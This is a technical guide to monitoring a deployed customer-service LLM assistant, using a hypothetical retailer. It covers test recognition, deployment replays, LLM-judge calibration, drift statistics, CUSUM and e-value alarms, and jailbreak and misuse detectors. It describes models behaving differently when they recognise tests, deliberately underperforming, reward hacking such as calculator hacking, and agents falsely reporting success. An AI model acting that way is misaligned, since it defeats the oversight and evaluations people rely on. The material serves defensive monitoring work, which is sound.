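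A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that varied by more than one percentage point with context. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another, in which adding or removing remarks about tests in the reasoning of openly available models had at most small effects on their answers. Removing a remark may leave the recognition intact, so these findings don't contradict Anthropic's. Li and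 colleagues point out that recognition may also make behaviour worse, if a model concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

The average effect appears to be small for most models tested so far, but it could be larger for a particular model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

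The gap would appear as worse behaviour towards customers than towards testers who make the same request. Comparing how often the model mentions being tested in each setting can give an earlier warning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a language model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in tests as it did with prompts from real use, except in tests that tried to break its safety rules. The report adds that a model may know it is being tested without mentioning it.

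The retailer can easily remove the most obvious clues that a conversation is a test. When GPT-5.2 identified traditional tests, its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Test customers should make typing errors, forget their order numbers and change their minds, as real customers do.

### Replaying real traffic

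A more thorough remedy is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI published an early version in 2025 under the name production evaluations, and Williams and colleagues developed it into deployment simulation. The unreleased model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations, and an automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then finalise the grading instructions for every known kind of misbehaviour and record a forecast of how often each will occur. If the company releases the model, they grade real use in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

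OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and some other traffic. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

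In 13 cases where a fault's frequency changed by at least half, the researchers could compare the replays with OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases and the tests in 7, which is about as good as chance. For GPT-5.4, however, the study found that the replays had no overall advantage over assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was more accurate in 9 of 20 categories. The replays were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially. Those categories matter most before a release, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

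Some forecasts were badly wrong. The replays predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, and say they have since fixed what they think was the main one. The GPT-5.4 forecasts weren't strictly made before release, because they included an update to the method made afterward, though the researchers hadn't yet looked at the results they were forecasting.

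Replays were also hard to tell from real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This was an easy case, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had conducted itself. In a test before release, the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that how realistic a record seems depends partly on which model wrote it, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. Replayed conversations might therefore seem more or less natural to a new model than its own.

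Tools also make it harder to replay past conversations realistically. If the retailer replayed last month's conversations through a new version of its assistant, it would need a fake refund tool and order records that looked as they did last month. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

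Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That accuracy is useful for an outsider but hardly enough to approve a release. OpenAI's companion post on the WildChat work adds that people who volunteer their conversations may leave out the sensitive ones.

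Replays can't find very rare failures either. OpenAI says its replay experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At the retailer's volume, a fault just below that limit could still affect a customer almost every day.

### What only scheduled tests can do

Scheduled tests are still worth funding despite these gaps, because monitoring starts only when the system is in use. Monitoring caught the GPT-4o fault within days, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. A test before release can prevent the harm altogether. OpenAI, for example, replayed staff coding sessions before deployment and found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

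A test can stop a release only if somebody acts on the result. OpenAI knew its expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update but released it anyway. The retailer should therefore decide before each round which results will block a release and who has the authority to block it, so that a bad result isn't set aside by default because a user trial was encouraging.

Scheduled tests can also reveal dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet. Before releasing its most advanced models, OpenAI checks whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Months of ordinary conversations wouldn't show this, because most users never ask for such help. Similarly, if no customer has ever asked the retailer's assistant for another customer's address, its records can't show whether it would give one, but a tester can find out by asking.

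Test recognition mainly makes low scores less reliable as evidence of safety, because a model that recognises a test of its abilities might deliberately do badly. If the model completes a dangerous task and testers have ruled out cheating, it has shown that it can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test.

Comparing two versions fairly requires holding everything else constant, which ordinary monitoring can't do. If the retailer replaces its assistant in late November, the old version will have served ordinary shoppers and the new one people buying presents. Any change in refund errors could come from either the assistant or the customers. In a scheduled test, both versions get the same conversations and the same grading. Anthropic compared Claude Code with and without the limit on reply length in this way. Assigning real customers to versions at random also makes the comparison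 fair, but it exposes some of them to an unproven version. The result also depends on what the company chooses to measure, as the GPT-4o trial showed.

Finally, scheduled tests give experts time to explore. An accountant and a fraud investigator could spend three days on an isolated copy of the retailer's assistant, combining partial refunds, gift cards and exchanges to see whether any sequence pays out more than the customer spent. They could repeat an odd result twenty times and change one detail at a time. On the live system, these experiments would move real money, and staff working through a queue of alerts would rarely have time for them.

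## Choosing signals and detecting gradual change

Between rounds of tests, the retailer depends on monitoring to notice if its assistant has got worse. It should decide which failures matter before looking at what data it has. Participants in NIST's workshops named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful, as a major obstacle to monitoring. For example, response times are easy to chart but don't show whether refunds broke the policy.

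### From failures to signals

For each failure on its list, the retailer needs a signal, meaning a quantity it can compute from its records that should change when the failure becomes more common. It also needs a way to check whether the failure has become more common when the signal changes.

| Failure | Signal | How the retailer confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that the policy doesn't allow | Refunds per 1,000 conversations, by product | Staff check sampled refunds against the order and the policy |
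| Wrong statements about warranties or returns | Share of replies that an LLM judge marks as wrong | Staff grade a sample of the same replies |
| Customers who get no useful answer | Requests for a person, repeat contacts within a week | Staff read a sample |
| Failed order look-ups | Error count from the look-up tool | The log is enough |
| Questions that the assistant has no information on | Share of conversations in each topic | Staff read conversations that fit no topic |

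The fast signals are ambiguous. Refunds may jump because the assistant has started approving them too readily or because a batch of kettles was faulty. Confirmation is more reliable but slower, and for some refunds it comes only when warehouse staff open the returned parcel.

Few users rate an assistant's answers, so ratings are a sparse signal. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model that checked the developers' next messages for approval or annoyance found one or the other in about 8% of turns, and its labels matched human readers' 75% of the time. These labels cover many more turns, but they still measure satisfaction, and a user may be content with a subtly wrong answer or annoyed by a correct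 one.

The people who do respond are also unrepresentative. One participant in the NIST workshops expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy users. For the retailer, the bias is worst for errors that lose it money, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. Complaints can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed, but they are a poor measure of how often a failure happens.

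### What to record and for how long

To judge a refund, staff need the conversation, the order, the refund and the policy text from that day, which are often stored in different systems. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as a barrier to monitoring. The simplest remedy is to give each conversation an identifier that every system stores with its records. Each record should also include the model version, the instruction version and the server name.

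Monitoring also needs records of how each measurement was made. The image-sharing company Pinterest estimates every day the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) says the company stores the sampled items from each run, their sampling weights, the language model's labels, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy used. When the estimate jumps, staff can relabel the same items to find out whether the content or the labelling changed.

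Full transcripts contain names, addresses and sometimes more sensitive information, and deleting the names may not protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify a user. Aggregated records are safer, but they leave out details that investigators need.

A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The retailer needs transcripts until the last confirmation can arrive. If customers have 30 days to return goods and the warehouse takes two weeks to inspect them, keeping transcripts for 60 days leaves some time to investigate. The retailer can keep a small labelled sample, with personal details removed, for as long as it serves as a reference. Daily counts by topic, version and outcome contain no customer's words, and the retailer should keep them for at least two years to compare one December with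 another. It must compute these counts before it deletes the transcripts. The law may require shorter or longer periods for some of these records.

### Which conversations to label

Random sampling gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so the failure rate in the sample estimates the rate in all traffic. But when failures are rare, staff spend most of their effort labeling conversations without any. If 0.5% of conversations go wrong, staff who label 2,000 will find about 10 failures. In sampling by suspicion, staff label conversations that a rule or model marks as risky. They find more failures this way, but they miss any that the rule or model overlooks, and the failure rate in their sample depends mostly on how it selects conversations.

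The retailer can combine the two if it records each conversation's chance of selection. Suppose a rule marks 10,000 of the day's 200,000 conversations as suspicious because the assistant first refused a refund and then granted it. Staff label 1,000 of these and find 60 failures. They also label 1,000 of the other 190,000 and find 2. Each labelled conversation represents 10 in the suspicious group and 190 in the other, so the estimate is

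60 × 10 + 2 × 190 = 980 failures, or 0.49% of conversations.

The raw share, 62 failures in 2,000, would have given a rate of 3.1%. Staff who read only suspicious conversations would have missed 380 of the 980.

In this example, the estimate's typical error is about 280 failures, only slightly less than the 315 for a random sample of 2,000 conversations. The error is this large because the estimate depends heavily on the two failures in the larger group. The method is worthwhile when the rule flags most of the failures.

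Pinterest's version gives each item a weight based on its number of views and a model's risk score, then corrects for the weights in the estimate. Every item keeps some chance of selection, however harmless it looks. For the same number of labels, the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but using its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide again because a few items with extreme weights dominated the result.

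### Correcting the judge

Labelling 2,000 conversations a day at two minutes each takes 67 hours of staff time. An LLM judge can grade all 200,000, but its count can fail to show the change the retailer wants to find.

Suppose the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. When 0.5% of conversations are real failures, it correctly flags 0.45% of all conversations and wrongly flags another 2.99%, for a total of about 3.4%. If real failures double to 1%, the total rises by only about 13%, to 3.9%.

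Rearranging the formula for the reported rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

A reported rate of 3.87% gives (3.87 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 1%. The formula needs the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have graded. It also derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of its examples, about 200 calibration answers narrow the interval to 10 percentage points.

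That might do for a benchmark score, but the retailer is looking for a change of half a percentage point. Their formula shows how much labeling that takes. To measure a failure rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points, staff could label about 5,000 random conversations without using the judge. To get the same precision from the judge's corrected figure, they would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations just to measure the judge's false-positive rate closely enough.

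The judge is more useful for choosing what staff read. If it replaces the refund rule in the sampling scheme above, and staff label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations, the typical error falls from 315 failures to about 157. Random sampling would need 8,000 labels to match that. The retailer should average the estimate over a week. It will vary a lot from day to day because most samples of 1,000 unflagged conversations will contain one failure or none.

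Pinterest reports the judge's uncorrected figure internally, but applies the correction formula when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. At the retailer, false positives make up nearly nine-tenths of the measured rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can also make matters worse when the judge's error rates differ between the models it grades. The correction formula divides by the judge's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. On a set of biology questions, this difference was 0.18 when one judge graded one model's answers and 0.53 when it graded another's. Applying a single calibration to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The retailer should therefore measure the judge's error rates again whenever it changes the assistant's model.

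*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can also lose its agreement with people merely because the cases it grades change. For example, a judge tuned on conversations about kettles and toasters may misgrade ones about sofa assembly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 items a week, drawn from each of the judge's possible decisions and weighted towards newer products. The team compares the judge with individual human raters on the same items, which is a fair standard because people also disagree with one another.

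### Setting a baseline

A baseline should come from a period when staff had checked the assistant's work and found it acceptable. It should cover whole weeks, because people ask different things on weekends than on weekdays, and it should stay fixed until somebody decides to replace it. If the retailer always compares this month with last month, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline and never stands out.

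Dobi and colleagues compare one week's average with another's and give a formula for the smallest change that this comparison will catch 80% of the time. That change is about 1.5 times the typical error of a single day's estimate. With 2,000 random labels a day, the retailer's daily error is about 0.16 percentage points, so it could expect to notice a rise from 0.5% to about 0.74%. This is a best case because errors on neighbouring days are often related.

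Separate baselines for each topic can reveal faults that don't show in an overall figure. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a decline in only one topic that a cheap judge couldn't detect. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the milder version of this decline, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a stronger judge graded 30% of the items. Tracking topics separately gives the retailer more signals to watch and more chances of a false alarm.

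### Drift in what customers ask

Labels are expensive, but counting topics costs almost nothing. The population stability index, which lenders use to check whether their applicants have changed, compares the share of cases in each category with the baseline:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose deliveries used to account for 50% of the retailer's conversations, order changes for 30% and refunds for 20%, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Deliveries add −0.1 × ln 0.8, or 0.022, to the index, order changes add nothing, and refunds add 0.1 × ln 1.5, or 0.041, for a total of about 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the usual rule, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. By this rule, the mix of conversations is stable,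 although the assistant now handles 60,000 refund conversations a day instead of 40,000.

The cut-offs are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2. They also aren't adjusted for sample size. Even when nothing has changed, the index averages about (k − 1)(1/N + 1/M), where k is the number of categories and N and M are the sample sizes. With ten categories and 100 conversations in each sample, that is 0.18, which would count as a small change under the rule. In simulations of 30-day monitoring periods, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the index gave frequent false alarms below about 200 samples.

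The critical review also describes a better threshold, based on the index's statistical distribution. With three categories and samples of 200 conversations each, the index exceeds 0.06 by chance about 5% of the time, so the retailer's shift would be borderline. With 200,000 conversations in each sample, the threshold drops to 0.00006. The shift would certainly be real, but the retailer would still have to decide whether it matters.

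The index can't measure anything the categories leave out. If customers start asking about furniture and "furniture" wasn't a category in the baseline, the formula divides by zero. If they ask new questions about refunds, the refund share may not change.

Two-sample tests on text embeddings can compare old and new conversations without sorting them into categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The best-known test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It takes the average similarity between pairs of old conversations, adds the average between pairs of new ones, and subtracts twice the average between old and new. If both samples come from the same traffic, the result is close to zero. To estimate how far from zero the result could be by chance, analysts repeatedly shuffle all the conversations together,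 split them into two samples, and redo the calculation.

Such a test can detect a change that no single conversation reveals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses embeddings to compare whole windows of queries with normal traffic, because people who copy a model through its API can send queries that each look plausible. But the test doesn't show what changed, and its result depends on the embedding, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes. An embedding that captures topic but not tone will miss customers growing angrier. It is also not yet settled which test to use. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how many old texts have another old text as their nearest neighbour, and reports results competitive with MMD's on artificial data and on the detection of machine-written text.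 The retailer could run the index daily, since anyone can read it, and an embedding test weekly to look for topics that the categories don't cover.

Neither method measures whether the assistant's answers are right. Suppose it mishandles 2% of refund conversations and 0.125% of all others. When refunds grow from 20% to 30% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.69%, though the failure rate for each type of conversation hasn't changed. Now suppose the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 and forgets to update the assistant. Many of the assistant's answers are now wrong, but customers keep asking the same questions, so tests of inputs won't detect a change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) makes the same distinction between drift in inputs, which may be benign, and a change in the right answer to a given input, which usually does harm and is hard to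 detect because nobody observes the right answer directly.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between predictive models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They tested the method on hospital data. The method would miss the retailer's forgotten policy change, though, if every model relied on the old policy. An alarm about a shift in inputs is best treated as a reason to label more conversations on the affected topic.

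### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Once it has a baseline, the retailer might run a standard significance test every morning and raise an alert if the result is significant at the 5% level. By design, such a test gives a false alarm on 5% of days when nothing has changed, or about 18 times a year. Testing ten signals this way gives about 180 false alarms a year, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

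Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. Li describes a common practice of retesting the latest stretch of data after every new observation. On simulated data in which nothing changed, this practice raised at least one false alarm in 75% of runs.

The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that this cut false alarms substantially but often made detectors less sensitive. The correction also discards information about patterns across tests, such as five slightly bad days in a row, which are strong evidence of a problem even if no single day is remarkable.

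### Adding up small differences

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a particular change. Suppose the retailer wants to detect a rise in failures from 0.5% to 1%. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each failure adds ln(0.01/0.005), or 0.693, to the score. Each good conversation subtracts ln(0.995/0.99), or 0.00504. A score that falls below zero is reset to zero, so a long run of good conversations can't leave a negative score that would delay detection of a later fault.

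If staff correctly label 2,000 random conversations a day, an ordinary day's sample has about 10 failures and changes the score by 6.9 − 10.0, or −3.1, so the score stays near zero. After the rise, a day's sample has about 20 failures and changes the score by 13.9 − 10.0, or +3.9.

The retailer sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept. If nothing has changed, a score that starts at any given conversation has at most an e^−h chance of ever reaching the threshold h. A false alarm can start at any conversation, so the average wait for one is at least e^h conversations. The retailer labels 730,000 conversations a year, and ln 730,000 is 13.5, so a threshold of 13.5 gives at most one false alarm a year on average. Rising by 3.9 a day, the score reaches that threshold in about 3.5 days, whereas a scheduled test that never missed the fault would take 45 days on average to detect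 it.

This threshold is very cautious, because scores that start at neighbouring conversations rise and fall together, so they aren't separate chances of a false alarm. A closer approximation to the average wait for a false alarm is (e^h − h − 1)/0.00155 conversations, or more than 600 years, where 0.00155 is the average fall in the score per conversation in normal times. A threshold of about 7 would give roughly one false alarm a year and detect the rise in about two days. But both figures assume that conversations are independent, and a courier's strike can produce thousands of related ones in a day. The retailer should therefore test any lower threshold on past data before relying on it.

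The speed depends heavily on the labels. The table uses the cautious threshold throughout.

| Labels per day | Threshold | Time to detect a doubling to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 by staff | 13.5 | 3.5 days |
| 200 by staff | 11.2 | 29 days |
| 2,000 by the judge | 13.5 | 25 days |
| 200,000 by the judge | 18.1 | 8 hours |

The alarm in the last row would also sound if the judge's false-positive rate rose gradually from 3% to 3.44% while the assistant stayed the same, so it is less reliable than it looks. The retailer could use the judge's alarm to decide when staff should label an extra 2,000 conversations, then use those labels to decide whether the assistant has got worse.

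CUSUM works best for the change it is tuned to detect. In this example, the score rises on average only if the failure rate exceeds about 0.72%, so the test could take months to react to a rise to 0.7%. A second score, tuned to a smaller rise, would catch it sooner. CUSUM is also poorly suited to rare attacks, because they may not appear in the labelled sample.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

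The bound behind the CUSUM threshold comes from an idea statisticians have developed quickly in recent years. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each conversation that the failure rate has risen, at odds that are fair if the rate is still 0.5%. With the bets that match the CUSUM example, the gambler's money doubles after each failure and shrinks by about half a percent after each good conversation. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the balance. The retailer can therefore check at any time and raise an alarm when the balance reaches $20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, whereas the standard test has a 5% chance of one every day.

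In statistics, an e-value is the factor by which each bet multiplies the money. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that bets like these reproduce Abraham Wald's sequential test but omit his rule for stopping early when nothing is wrong.

A gambler who always bets the same way will be nearly broke when a fault arrives. After 100 normal days at 2,000 labels a day, the logarithm of the balance would be about −309, and the balance would need about 80 days of doubled failures to reach 20 dollars. To avoid this, the gambler can base each bet on recent results and stake little while they show no sign of a change. Alternatively, the game can restart, as it does in CUSUM, but the guarantee then limits the number of false alarms per year rather than the chance of ever having one.

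Li applied this to work out whether an alarm based on the judge's grades came from a change in the assistant or in the judge. The method sets aside a fixed group of human-labeled items, called anchors, which the judge regrades at regular intervals during monitoring. Changes to the assistant can't affect these items, so if the judge's grades on them shift, the judge has changed. The method runs one betting test on the anchors and another on the live traffic. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the live-traffic test does, the method attributes the change to the judge.

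Li tested the method on two public datasets of graded answers and summaries, using 200 anchors, one of which the judge graded after every five live items. When Li replaced the judge with a different version of the same company's model, the anchor test detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. When Li told the judge to mark more strictly, which made the assistant seem worse, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. When nothing changed, the anchor test gave a false alarm in about 3% of runs. A version of CUSUM, calibrated to a similar false-alarm rate, detected the new judge in only 8% of runs on the first dataset.

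The method needs many anchors. With 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed most of the judge's changes to the assistant. The tests also used short simulated streams of 1,200 items, and in 17 of 60 runs on the first dataset the method missed a real decline in the assistant. As *PromptOps* makes clear, anchors can also miss the judge's errors on new kinds of questions. If customers start asking about sofas and the judge is bad at grading answers about them, its grades on the old anchors won't change. To catch this, the retailer needs a fresh weekly sample as well as the fixed one.

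*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) reduces the number of human labels that such tests need by combining a few labels with a model's predictions for the remaining cases. In one experiment, this method located a change in a deployed model's quality that a test using only the labels missed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends betting-based monitoring to unstructured data, and *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential tests to improve the reliability of programs that check AI agents' work.

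The guarantees depend on assumptions that real data can violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed streams of real forecasts through change detectors of this family, which raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper also traced the damage in its own system to the automatic response the alarms triggered. It recommends publishing the number of alarms the detector raised on clean data alongside any claim of continuous validity. For the retailer, that means replaying a month of data that staff have already checked and counting the alarms before letting any alarm change how the assistant runs.

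## Detecting rare misuse and unfamiliar behaviour

Suppose 20 of the retailer's 200,000 daily conversations are attacks, such as attempts to talk the assistant into giving refunds that aren't owed. Staff who label 2,000 random conversations a day will see about one attack every five days. To find the rest, the retailer needs a detector that reads every conversation, and even if the detector is good, most of its alarms will be false.

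### Why most alerts are false

Take a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 19 of the 20 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 199,980 harmless conversations, or about 2,000. Its precision is 19/2,019, just under 1%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether LLM judges can spot hidden intentions in models' answers, gives the general formula:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

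When attacks are this rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alert a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 1,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

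Published scores often don't show how many of a detector's alerts will be false when attacks are rare. Researchers commonly report the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case (0.5 for guessing), which doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were real attacks. With attacks at 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts were real.

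Precision depended as much on the kind of harmless case. At the 2% rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were plainly harmless, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. A retailer whose customers often argue about refunds they are owed should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 10%, instead of scores that depend on the base rate. This makes detectors comparable, but at the retailer a 10% false-positive rate would mean 20,000 false alerts a day.

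### Adding a second stage

The usual remedy is to pass the first detector's alerts to a more careful one. Suppose the second stage has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate. It keeps about 17 of the 19 true alerts and 40 of the 2,000 false ones. Precision rises to about 30%, but the retailer misses three attacks a day instead of one.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that the second is no more likely to err on a conversation the first has flagged than on any other. That is optimistic, because both stages may wrongly flag an angry customer as a fraudster when she demands a refund she is owed. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of the harmless conversations that reach it, 400 false alerts remain and precision is only 4%. In the worst case, the second stage wrongly flags every harmless conversation that the first did, and so removes no false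 alerts.

Overlap among missed attacks, by contrast, increases the number caught here. If the second stage would also have missed the one attack that the first stage missed, the pair catches 18 attacks instead of 17.

A real system gives a rough idea of how much false alarms overlap between stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. In one version, the second stage on its own flagged 0.1% of the conversations in the public WildChat collection. The first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, so if the two stages' errors were independent, the system would have refused about 0.01% of conversations. It actually refused 0.036%. Overlapping false alarms would raise the rate in this way, though some of the refusals may have stopped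 real attacks, and WildChat differs from Anthropic's own traffic.

The retailer can measure the overlap by having staff label 500 first-stage alerts. Nearly all first-stage alerts are false, so about 495 of these will be harmless. Running the second stage on the harmless ones will show whether its false-positive rate on them is nearer 2% or 20%.

### Rules, classifiers, probes and judges

| Detector | Speed and cost | What it requires | What it tends to miss |
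|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Instant and almost free | Someone who can state the pattern | Rewordings, and anything its author didn't foresee |
| Trained text classifier | Usually fast; cost depends on its size | Labelled examples, renewed often | New kinds of attack |
| Probe | Almost free once the assistant's model has run | Labelled examples and access to the model's internals | Attacks unlike its training examples |
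| LLM judge | Seconds; can cost as much as the assistant itself | Written instructions | Harm that doesn't show in the material it reads |

Fixed rules work best on numbers because they don't have to interpret language. For example, a rule can flag a customer's fourth refund in a month. Rules that search for suspicious wording do badly, at least in *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for AI agents that overstep their instructions. A set of fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad cases but flagged 78% of the harmless ones, while an LLM judge caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%. About 8% of the test cases were bad, so 60% of the judge's alerts were real. The retailer's base rate is about 800 times lower, so the judge's error rates would produce about 11,200 false alerts a day there, and only 0.17% of all alerts would be real.

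A text classifier, which is trained on labelled examples, has to keep up as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier caught 98.0% of them when trained only on the first month of data and 99.8% when retrained weekly. The first figure has a margin of two points, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. Weekly retraining worked as well with the classifier's own labels as with real ones.

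LLM judges are much slower than small classifiers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) timed a small classifier at 1.19 milliseconds per case and a judge at about 4,000. The retailer's daily traffic would take four minutes of computing with the classifier and 222 hours with the judge, though many judges can run at once. The classifier was also better at finding agents that wrongly reported success. When each detector flagged 10% of cases, the classifier found 72% of these failures and the best judge found 13%. A classifier trained for one narrow job can therefore beat a general-purpose judge, but it will be of little use for other jobs.

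A judge's performance also depends on its instructions. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 set-ups on attacks in which a harmful instruction reaches the assistant inside something it reads, such as an email. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while those that assessed what the assistant did reached 0.99. The retailer's judge should therefore be given the refund as well as the conversation.

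Probes use numbers called activations, which a language model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the assistant's model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for one probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. A retailer that rents its model has to rely on the supplier's probes.

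### Classifiers and probes in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of these defences, which used text classifiers trained on artificial examples derived from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reported that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. They also added 23.7% to computing costs, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

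In the second generation, a probe screens every exchange first and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The final score combines the results of the probe and the classifier. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

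Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, setting the cost of the oldest at 100. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
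| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear. The robustness ranking is less certain, because counts of one and two vulnerabilities are too small to distinguish the designs, and the testers' questions and rewards changed between rounds. The refusal rates also include any real attacks that the system stopped. For the retailer, a detector that flagged 0.05% of conversations would raise 100 alerts a day. With only 20 attacks to find, at most a fifth of those alerts could be for real attacks.

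The experiments also provide some evidence about the independence assumption. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. The comparison didn't cover whether they also raise false alarms on different harmless conversations.

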